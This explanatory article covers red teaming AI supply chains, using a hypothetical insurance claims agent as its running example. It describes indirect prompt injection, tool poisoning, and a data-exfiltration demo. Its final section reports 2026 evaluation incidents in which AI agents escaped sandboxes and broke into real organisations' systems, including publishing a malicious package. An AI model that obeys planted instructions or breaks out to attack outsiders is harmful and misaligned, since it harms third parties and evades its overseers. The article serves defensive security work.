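# Red Teaming AI Supply Chains

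## What an AI supply chain is and why testing the model alone is not enough

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses. An AI supply chain is all the third-party software, models, data and services that an AI product depends on. Red teaming an AI supply chain means attacking those parts, individually and in combination, to find their weaknesses before real attackers do.

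*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency was using independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems. The term caught on in AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, it has mostly meant trying to get wrong or harmful output from a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next.

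The model is only one component of a finished product. A component is any part that is made or run separately, including a data source. Its supplier is the organisation or person that makes or runs it, and the deployer is the organisation that assembles the components and offers or uses the result. Conventional software also has supply chains, which consist mainly of code that programmers take from one another. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes AI supply chains as adding models, datasets and specialised development platforms. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with foreign counterparts, also includes infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

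### A claims assistant with twelve components

A hypothetical travel insurer has built an assistant to handle claims. When a customer emails to say that an airline has cancelled her flight, the assistant reads the email, looks up her policy, checks the cancellation, pays her and replies. The insurer is the deployer of this assistant, which it built mostly from other people's work.

The model is hosted on a cloud platform, and the insurer sends it text and gets text back. Requests go through a gateway, which is software that forwards an application's requests to one or more model providers and holds the keys for those providers.

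Since the model lacks information about this customer's policy, the assistant uses retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and adding their text to the model's input along with the question. Software first splits the insurer's policies and past claims into passages. An embedding model, a small model that the insurer has downloaded, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector database stores these lists as a searchable index. When an e-mail arrives, the same embedding model converts it, the database returns the passages with the closest numbers, and the assistant adds them to the model's input. Besides this index, the assistant retrieves text from web search and the mailbox for incoming customer e-mail.

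The model described so far only writes text. The insurer has made it an agent, a model that can take actions through tools, by adding an agent framework, which is code that runs a loop. The model writes a structured request, such as one to pay a certain sum into a certain account. The framework turns the request into a call to an outside service and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. The tools come from tool servers, programs that offer tools to AI applications. The assistant connects to them over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling outside tools. Discovery affects security because each server sends descriptions of its tools, which also go into the model's input. The insurer uses one tool server for payments and another for sending e-mail. It has also installed a skill, which is a package of instructions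 with a small script that extends the agent. The skill comes from an online marketplace and lets the agent process foreign medical bills.

| Component | Type of supplier |
|---|---|
| Hosted model | Commercial model developer |
| Cloud platform | Large cloud company |
| Gateway | Open-source project, whose software the insurer runs itself |
| Downloaded embedding model | University research group, through a public model hub |
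| Vector database | Specialist database company |
| Index of policies and past claims | The insurer itself |
| Web search | Search-engine company |
| Incoming customer e-mail | Customers, and anyone else who writes to the address |
| Payment tool server | Payment processor |
| E-mail-sending tool server | Independent developer |
| Marketplace skill | Individual publisher |
| Agent framework | Start-up with an open-source product |

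Claimants wrote much of the text in the past claims, so outsiders have in effect been contributing to the index for years, even though it belongs to the insurer and looks like the safe row.

### Why weaknesses gather around the model

The model receives text from most of these components as a single sequence, including the insurer's instructions, the customer's e-mail, the retrieved passages, the search results and the tool descriptions. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from material to work on. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, only ever a "next token" (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

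Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The Record gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it. In the claims assistant, the hidden text could be in a hotel invoice attached to a claim, on a web page about cancelled flights, or in the description that a tool server supplies. The last variant is called tool poisoning.

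Mixing instructions with data is an old mistake. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models with the telephone network before the 1980s, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands at the switch. AT&T stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Programmers prevent SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query, in a similar way, by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no second channel. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training models to tell the two apart and by filtering inputs, but the NCSC thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop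 such attacks completely.

The claims assistant can make payments as well as write text, so misleading it can do more than embarrass the insurer. Customers cannot order transfers from the insurer's account, but the assistant can, and anyone who steers it with hidden text can use that power. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own. According to The Record, the NCSC prefers this description to the comparison with code injection, though the usual fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models.

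Some components get their power more directly. Third-party skills, as *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) points out, work as executable extensions of the agent. The script in the insurer's marketplace skill runs where the agent runs, with whatever access the insurer has left open there. A downloaded model can bring code with it as well: a model repository can contain programs that execute when somebody loads the model, a risk that *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists beside malicious adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights untouched. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model.)

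Much of the danger, however, comes from the software around the model. The gateway, the vector database and the agent framework are programs, often fairly new ones, and they have the same kinds of faults as other software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) examined 295 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages, that mention language-model components and were published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. It found no new class of coding weakness. The most common fault was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds stored data from an untrusted file in a way that lets the file run code. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix at the time of collection.

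The team then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of ten language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Forty-four were labelled "supply chain", 20 "excessive agency" (a model with more power to act than is safe) and 18 "prompt injection", and 37 got more than one label. Seven combined prompt injection with excessive agency and careless handling of the model's output. In one advisory, the attacker's text shapes the values that the model writes into a tool request, and the software passes those values unchecked to something that executes commands. Programmers already knew about this last flaw in the 1990s, but the route to it through a model is new.

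The 44 comes from a database of flaws in packages, which is almost bound to produce supply-chain labels and contains only flaws that someone found and disclosed. It therefore does not measure a share of attacks. The absence of new weakness classes also calls for some caution, because GitHub's form records the coding fault but has no field for the model's part in the exploit, a limitation that Shifat and colleagues stress.

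### The size of the chain and four gaps in it

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) tried to measure how much software an AI product depends on. They listed the roles that software fills in such a product, from collecting training data to serving answers, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept only the projects whose use in production was documented by a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, which left 48. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages their developers chose to build on. Those packages have dependencies of their own, and tracing them all gave 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only 82.6 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects, so for every line an operator knowingly chooses, the dependencies add nearly four more.

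These figures measure size, not risk, and a tiny package can let an attacker in while a huge one is secure. A company may not run this particular set of 48, and a deployer that rents its model, as the insurer does, leaves most of the training software on its supplier's machines. The count is also too low in one respect, because it omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code. Still, nobody is going to inspect 11,508 packages by hand, so a red team has to choose which ones to examine.

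Shared infrastructure, such as the tools that build, package and monitor software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines counted. A break-in there can reach everything built on it, as happened early in 2026 when attackers published a backdoored release of the LiteLLM gateway.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue in the KTH paper that AI systems lack four properties that well-run conventional software has. This argument is more useful to a tester than the other half of the paper.

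Verifiability is the ability to check independently that a component is what its maker claims. With ordinary code, a second party can rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with the original bit for bit. Two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a second party can't verify a model by retraining it and comparing the weights. The insurer can confirm from a file's digital fingerprint that its embedding model is the file the research group uploaded. The fingerprint doesn't show how the group trained the model or whether an intruder had access to the group's computers at the time.

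Versioning is the ability to pin a working combination of parts and return to it. The insurer's index works only with the embedding model that produced its numbers, but no file records this dependency. If an engineer updates the embedding model without updating the index, the assistant returns poor search results and reports no error. With a hosted model, the provider decides when the version changes. In an early and much-cited case, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% on one benchmark over three months. Some providers sell access to dated versions, which the KTH account largely overlooks, but they eventually retire those too.

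Observability is the ability to notice that a system's behaviour has changed and to find the part responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a product whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the retrieval index, tighten a filter and edit the standing instructions. Speed and error rates stay normal, so the operators may learn of the problem only from complaints, and by then they will have made further changes that could also be the cause.

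Traceability is the ability to list everything a component came from and everything others have made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, contained more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on the dataset. The Observatory recommended withdrawing these models where feasible, but no software existed that could list them.

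The 11,508 packages in the count are ordinary ones, which package managers can pin and fingerprint. The four gaps mostly involve models, datasets and hosted services, which the count leaves out. The KTH researchers use cases to argue that the gaps exist, but do not measure how often they cause damage. Even so, a red-team result seems to hold only for one combination of versions on one day, and the insurer may be unable to record that combination in full, let alone restore it.

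### Testing a model and testing a system

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of attacks that bypass the model. It describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Roughly three-quarters of the products were not bare models: 45% were apps and features, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, while the other 24% were models (SC Media, *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*).

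In one operation, Microsoft's AI red team tested an application that processed video with generative AI. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, an open-source library for handling video files. A specially made file could cause the library to send requests from inside the service's network and reach internal resources that outsiders could not access directly. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, was well known long before language models. Microsoft's engineers updated the library and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Testing the model with prompts alone would have missed the flaw. Microsoft's summary of the work advises AI red teams to look for both old and new weaknesses.

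Another operation involved the model and other components, and a fault in any one of them would not have been enough. The team used prompts in a language rare in training data to find the names of internal functions, then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called them. Running the script exposed private user data.

These are a company's reports on its own products, and they are now dated. The red team chose which five cases to publish and gave no count of how many weaknesses were in models, in libraries or in the connections between them. The claim that attacks on whole systems often work best therefore rests on the team's considerable experience, which outsiders cannot check. The percentages measure where the team spent its effort, not where the flaws were. Microsoft's testers could also take a finding to product teams in the same company, while the travel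 insurer has to persuade a payment processor, a university and a stranger on a marketplace.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that current red teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the rest of the system. Red teaming a model, which they call the micro level, means probing it for the limits of its abilities, unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, and risks in the model itself. Red teaming a system, the macro level, covers the product's whole life in seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. It examines third-party libraries, the points where components join, how updates arrive, and whether the problem needed AI at all.

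Their argument has no measurements to support it, and the macro level is so broad that a security team could hardly ever finish testing it. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. The narrower point, that testing the model alone is not enough, still holds up well. A deployed product behaves differently from its model in isolation because filters block or rewrite the model's output, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that the difference can be substantial. The product can be safer or riskier than the model. A filter may stop an answer that the bare model would have given, while a sentence that looks harmless in a chat window can cause a financial loss if the product has a payment tool.

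Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. If the insurer designs everything around that assumption, it should hardly matter which model it buys, and testing the model might seem a waste of time.

The choice of model matters a good deal in practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection on 13 models, using a common set of 41 scenarios. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could choose where to spend their effort, so the comparison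 is not perfectly even, and the models date from 2025. The attackers also saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger, which a real outsider seldom would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Even at the lowest rate, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. If each e-mail to the claims assistant had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 got through would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an outsider who knows less would do worse on each, though one who learns from failures would do better over time. The insurer can use a comparison of this sort to choose a model, but it can find out whether an e-mail that gets through leads to a payment only by testing the assembled assistant. The outcome depends on the payment tool server, the spending limit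 set there, and whether a clerk must approve the transfer.

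## Listing the components and choosing what to test

The travel insurer's twelve components can form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. A small team cannot attack all 286 combinations, and it would learn nothing from many of them because their components never affect one another. To find the few that matter, the team lists every component, diagrams how data moves between them, marks where data passes from one party to another, writes down the routes an attacker could take, and ranks those routes.

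### The inventory

For each component, the team records the supplier, the version, the permissions and the update channel, which is the route by which changes arrive. Leaving out the suppliers, five of the insurer's entries might look like this:

| Component | Version | Permissions | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider's name for it; no file to fingerprint | Reads everything in its input, requests tool calls | Provider changes it on its own machines |
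| Downloaded embedding model | Fingerprint of the file | Reads policies, claims and e-mails | An engineer at the insurer downloads a new file |
| Index of policies and past claims | None that lasts a day | Holds medical and travel details | Every closed claim adds text |
| E-mail-sending tool server | Package number and a fingerprint of its tool descriptions | Sends mail from the insurer's address | Its developer, at any time |
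| Marketplace skill | Package number and fingerprint | Runs a script where the agent runs | Its publisher, through the marketplace |

Permissions take the most work. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) notes that a list of packages may show that an agent includes a browser library but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. It suggests asking what the agent can do without a human, which outside systems it can affect, what sensitive data it can see or remember, and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident. The team should check the answers against the assistant's actual credentials, because a key meant for paying claims may also give access to the records of everyone the insurer has paid.

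Software companies already exchange part of this information as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The baseline in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners, includes each component's name, version, producer, licence, dependencies and hash (a fingerprint computed from the file). The list's author must state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld. The two widely used formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. An SBOM is most useful when somebody finds a backdoor in a gateway release, because the insurer can immediately check whether it runs that version.

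CISA added no fields for AI and instead refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. This voluntary list fills in an outline from June 2025, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list has seven groups of entries, which cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance figures. The entry on data flow is probably the most useful to a red team, since it describes how data moves between components and which outside services the system calls. The working group considered an entry for an AI system's autonomy but left it out, noting that countries may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety requirements.

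An insurer that completed every entry on the G7 list would still know too little about what influences its assistant, because the list has no separate entry for the tool descriptions the model reads. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that an outside tool server is more than an installed package, because its tool names, descriptions and parameters directly affect what the agent plans and calls. The developer of the e-mail server can rewrite a description without changing the package's version number, so the team should save the text itself.

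Prompts have no separate entry either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would add the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and the initial contents of the agent's memory. Neither belongs to any software package. An employee can change how much the assistant refunds by editing one sentence in the system prompt, and nobody would issue a new software version for that edit.

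Live documents are harder to record. The G7 list has a field for a dataset's hash, but a hash of the insurer's index goes out of date when the next claim closes, and web search has no file to hash. The team can at least record who can add text to each source.

The G7 group tells authors to enter the hosted model's hash as unknown if they have no access to the file. That is honest, but it will not reveal an unannounced update by the provider. An unchanged version name will not reveal one either, which is the versioning gap that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. CISA concedes that cloud software changes so often that issuing a new bill of materials each time may overwhelm both producer and operator. As a cheap partial remedy, the insurer could send the model the same few dozen questions every week and compare the answers, though these will vary somewhat even when the model has not changed.

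Newer formats are meant to fill these gaps. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, the current version, which already covers services and machine-learning models. OWASP CycloneDX's *cyclonedx v2.0 coming soon* announces a version planned for autumn 2026 that will also record trust boundaries, data flows, the tools an agent may call, the actions that need human approval, and the agent's observed behaviour. Red-team results would fit in the field for observed behaviour.

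Dutta and Moharir built a format to supplement the existing ones. They report that it covers 14 of 16 capabilities, against 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 for an AI bill of materials, but the comparison favours the information they designed their format to hold. They also altered the records of 13 open-source agents in 33 places, for example by adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every change. This shows that the software can compare two files, but it will miss a supplier's change to a tool if nobody updates the file.

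### From data flows to attack paths

Once the list is complete, the team draws an arrow for every flow of data or control, such as from the mailbox to the model, or from the model through the agent framework to the payment server. Software can produce a first draft. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a tool that analyses an agent's source code to find which tools each agent can call and which resources those tools can reach. The insurer's source code does not contain the descriptions that an outside server sends while the assistant is running, so the team has to add the arrows for those itself.

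The team next identifies the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. The insurer has one at the mailbox, one at web search and one at each outside tool server. It needs another in front of its own index, because claimants wrote much of the text there. The model's input has no such boundaries within it, so the team should assume that any text the model receives can influence any action it takes. An attack path is a route from something an outsider can influence, through one or more components, to a harm.

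A simple rule helps spot such paths for data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, posted on 16 June 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) warned against combining three things in one agent: exposure to text that an attacker controls, access to private data, and a way to send data out. If any of the three is missing, theft by injection fails, because the attacker cannot give instructions, has no private data to steal, or cannot get the data out. Researchers already knew that injected instructions could leak data, but this post appears to be the first to state the rule under its now familiar name.

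Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity that had all three elements of the trifecta. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like an integration guide. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then used a browser agent to send them to a malicious site. Browsing can send data out as well as bring it in, because a request for a web address transmits whatever the address contains.

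The rule does not cover every harm. Outside text combined with the authority to act is enough to cause an unauthorised payment or get a valid claim rejected or a record deleted, without any private data leaving the insurer. The rule also does not help against malicious code from a supplier, since a backdoored gateway can copy every request that passes through it without injecting anything. For its own count, the insurer's team therefore widens "private data" to "private data or authority", and "a way to send data out" to any action with an effect outside the company.

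### Ranking twelve paths

Three components let an outsider add text to the model's input: customer e-mail, web search, and the e-mail-sending tool server, through its tool descriptions. The index of policies and past claims is worth attacking, and so is the payment account, which gives access to payee records and the power to make payments. The assistant has two outbound channels, e-mail and payments. Combining each entry point with each target and each outbound channel gives twelve attack paths (3 × 2 × 2).

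The number of paths depends on what the team counts as an entry point or an exit. The team counts the text of past claims as customer e-mail because the claims came in through the mailbox, even though a hidden instruction may sit in the index for months before the assistant reads it. Adding the marketplace skill as an entry point would raise the total to sixteen. If the assistant could open any web address, as Antigravity's browser agent could, there would be a third exit and eighteen paths.

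The team then scores each path from 1 to 3 on three counts. *Reach* is how easily an outsider can get text in. Customer e-mail scores 3 because anyone can write to the insurer, web search 2 because a page must first appear in the results, and the tool description 1 because only the developer is supposed to edit it. *Ease of change* is how easily the text can change without the insurer noticing. The tool description scores 3 because the server can send a new one whenever the assistant connects, and the other two score 2.

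*Permissions* measure the damage that the target and the exit allow together. Paying money out scores 3 and e-mailing past claims scores 2. E-mailing payee records scores 1, on the assumption that the payment server shows only a few at a time. Smuggling claim details out in a payment's short reference line also scores 1. The team multiplies the three scores:

| Entry point (reach × ease of change) | Payment account, out by payment (3) | Past claims, out by e-mail (2) | Payee records, out by e-mail (1) | Past claims, out by payment reference (1) |
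|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer e-mail (3 × 2) | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Web search (2 × 2) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool description (1 × 3) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A payment triggered by a customer's e-mail ranks first, with a product of 18. A payment triggered by a web page and the theft of past claims through customer e-mail tie for second, and a payment triggered by a tool description ranks fourth. The products only rank the paths, so 18 does not mean twice the danger of 9.

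The least certain score is the 1 for the tool description's reach, because the insurer doesn't know how well the developer protects the account that publishes the server. If a stolen password is enough to get in, the score should perhaps be 2, which raises the payment path in that row from 9 to 18, the same as customer e-mail. If the developer accepts changes from strangers without reading them, the score is 3 and the path rises to 27, the highest in the table. The team should enter "9 to 27" and test the path early, or e-mail the developer to ask who can publish changes.

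The permissions scores can be wrong too. If a clerk has to approve every transfer and actually checks each one, the payments score might fall from 3 to 1. The theft of past claims by e-mail would then move to the top of the list.

### What threat catalogues add

A team can also start from a published catalogue of threats. The 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten for language-model applications includes prompt injection, supply-chain weaknesses, excessive agency and faults in vector databases. OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications, from December 2025, focuses on what can go wrong when a model acts, such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory. MITRE ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as gaining access or taking data out, and adds case studies. The agentic list fits the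 claims assistant most closely, but the language-model list is more useful for retrieval. ATLAS is the most helpful of the three for writing an attack path as a series of steps.

A team can use catalogues to find threats it would have overlooked. For example, OWASP's language-model list includes unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up the deployer's computing bill. None of the insurer's twelve paths covers that threat.

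A team that goes through a catalogue item by item can still miss an attack that combines several items. Suppose only the assistant can query the insurer's index, so a tester marks data disclosure as covered. The e-mail tool replies only to the person who wrote in, so the tester also marks excessive agency as covered. An attacker then e-mails the insurer, using hidden text to instruct the assistant to look up similar claims by other customers and quote them in its reply. Both controls work as intended, since the assistant made the query and the attacker is the permitted recipient. Dutta and Moharir's scenarios and OWASP's entries would each describe part of this attack, but the team sees the whole attack only by following the arrows from the mailbox to the index and back out.

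### Matching the method to the component

Once the team has chosen its paths, it must decide what evidence would prove a weakness. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source toolkit from the Chinese technology company Tencent. They divide an AI system into four layers (infrastructure, tools, the agent's behaviour and the model), argue that each needs its own kind of evidence, and recommend the method that can supply it with the fewest resources.

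Fixed rules are enough for known software such as the insurer's gateway and vector database. The toolkit sends requests to a server, recognises the product from its replies, looks for a version number and checks what it finds against 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 components. Some rules confirm an exposure directly, for instance by fetching a configuration file that should not be public. Most give weaker evidence because they only match a version number, and 87 have no version condition, so they report a vulnerability whenever the toolkit recognises the product, whatever its version.

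The toolkit also treats the version label "latest" as the highest possible version, so a copy labeled "latest" that the insurer installed a year ago could pass as up to date.

Fixed rules cannot detect whether a tool description misleads the model, or whether a value from an e-mail can end up in a command. For tool servers and skills, the toolkit therefore uses a language model to read the code and descriptions, look for flaws, and then review its findings to remove false alarms. It can also call the tools on a live server. Yang and colleagues treat the material under review as untrusted because it may contain instructions meant to fool the reviewing model.

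A deployed agent needs to be tested through conversation, with a model playing the attacker over several turns. If a marker string that the testers planted appears in the agent's output, they have proof of a leak. A single answer would show little about how well the bare model resists attacks, so the toolkit applies more than 26 attack techniques to prompts from sixteen datasets and has another model judge how often they succeed.

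Yang and colleagues are assessing their own tool, and they concede that their rule counts "describe scope, not effectiveness". Matching methods to layers is still useful, but it fits the claims assistant imperfectly because retrieval sources have no layer of their own and an attack path usually crosses several layers.

The scheme also calls for repeated trials only when testing the model, but the success of an injection against the whole assistant depends just as much on chance. If the true success rate were as low as the 0.5% that Dziemian and colleagues reported for the most resistant model, 100 failures in a row would be weak evidence that the attack can't succeed. The insurer should plan on several hundred attempts for the payment path at the top of its table.

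## Getting permission from suppliers and setting limits on the test

The claims assistant's highest-ranked attack path runs from a customer's e-mail to a payment. To test it, the insurer's team sends an e-mail with hidden instructions to its own mailbox. The text travels through the cloud company's machines to the model, and if the attack works, a request reaches the payment processor. The insurer owns the mailbox but not the rest of the route. If its employees attack the whole route with only their manager's permission, they may break a contract, commit a crime or harm people who don't know about the test.

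### Whose consent counts

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access to a program or data is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from someone who is. The insurer's managers can therefore consent to access to the insurer's own index, but not to the payment server, because the payment processor controls access to it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the authorisation given. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that act. That policy does not stop a supplier from suing, and it does not bind prosecutors in other countries.

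A test e-mail is harder to classify legally than a break-in, because the assistant calls the payment server with a valid key that the processor issued for payment requests. It is far from clear whether a request triggered by hidden text in the e-mail counts as unauthorised access, and the contract will probably matter more than the criminal law. Terms of service often forbid customers to probe a service for weaknesses, and model developers commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Breaking these terms is not automatically a crime, but the supplier can suspend the account, which would stop the insurer from processing real claims.

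The big cloud companies are more permissive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on their own cloud systems without asking each time, within published limits. For example, customers may not attack one another or flood a system until it stops working. This permission can cover the insurer's gateway, but not a model or tool server that another company runs on the same cloud. The rules change, so the team should keep a dated copy of the ones it relied on.

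Some companies also publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and keep to stated conditions. These promises developed to cover research on ordinary software flaws, and in March 2024 AI researchers published an open letter asking AI developers to extend them to research on models. The insurer should check whether a supplier's promise covers tests of the model's behaviour and whether it protects the insurer's account from suspension. A safe harbour binds only the company that gives it, so the model developer's promise would not stop the payment processor from taking legal action.

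Some researchers don't ask for permission, as in a live survey of MCP servers whose owners had not consented beforehand. The insurer has less excuse, because it already deals with most of its suppliers. It should send each supplier a letter listing the dates, the test accounts, the network addresses that the attacks will come from and the kinds of attack. The letter should ask for written permission from someone with the authority to give it, and the insurer should treat no reply as a refusal.

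### Live service, test account or private copy

The permissions the insurer needs depend on where it runs the test. It can attack the live service, use a separate test account at the supplier, or build a private copy that replaces the suppliers with stand-ins, which are small programs that imitate outside services.

| Setting | What it reveals | What it hides | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
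| Live service | The real permissions, spending limits and alarms | Rare successes, because the team can risk only a few attempts | Customers, payees, suppliers and the suppliers' other customers |
| Test account at the supplier | How the supplier's software handles hostile requests | Any difference between the test and live systems, such as missing fraud checks | The supplier and others who share its test systems |
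| Private copy with stand-ins | How often the model obeys hidden text, over hundreds of attempts | The supplier's real checks and its latest changes | Nobody, if the copy has no way out |

To test the payment path, the insurer could begin with a stand-in payment server that records every request but makes no payments. Suppose the assistant sends three fraudulent requests in 600 attempts. The team then knows that the attack can get past the model, but not whether the processor would have refused the payments. To learn more, the team can repeat those three requests in the processor's test account. If that account has no fraud screening, the team can ask the processor to confirm the live settings, or attempt one tiny live payment between two of the insurer's own accounts.

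The insurer can make a private copy of its assistant but not of the hosted model, so testing the copy still sends hostile text to the model developer and requires the developer's permission. Ideally, that permission would cover a separate account, so that a suspension would not affect real claims. Using a downloaded model would avoid the problem, but the insurer would then be testing a different product, and Dziemian and colleagues found that models differ widely in their resistance to injection.

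A private copy also has no access to the open internet. Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' models before release, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that realistic evaluations sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That is a fair point about measuring how well a model can hack, but the insurer rarely needs internet access because it can put hidden instructions in stored web pages and have a stand-in search engine return them.

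### Evaluations that reached outsiders in 2026

Testing on a private copy protects outsiders only if the copy can't reach outside systems. In 2026 several AI developers found that their models had left simulated or isolated environments and broken into the systems of organisations that had not consented. These evaluations tested hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so the models were far more aggressive than a claims assistant would be. The cases still matter to the insurer, particularly if it uses an AI agent to carry out the attacks.

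OpenAI had set up its own environment for ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in its evaluations reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve their test tasks, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

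OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had controlled an internal package service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before agents got out again.

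Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI does not blame a contractor and accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. It lacked a stop condition that did not depend on the judgement of whoever was on duty, and a matching condition for restarting. Under a rule it has since adopted for the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

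METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June came before that period, so the public account of it relies on OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the environment, had left the connection open. One invented company shared its name with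 a real website, and in four runs the models attacked the real company behind it. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed and ran.

The test lacked a rule restricting the models to the listed targets. Irregular says that the instructions for the scenario with the shared name gave the target's name and internal addresses, and that nobody told the models to attack the real site. Anthropic says that its prompts set no limits on where the models could look. Both accounts can be true, because instructions can name a target without putting everything else out of bounds.

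Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and Irregular attributed the clash of names to a human oversight. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' conduct. It withdrew that judgement in a September assessment after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It also disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which a model broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task, so an attacking agent needs a permitted way to give up.

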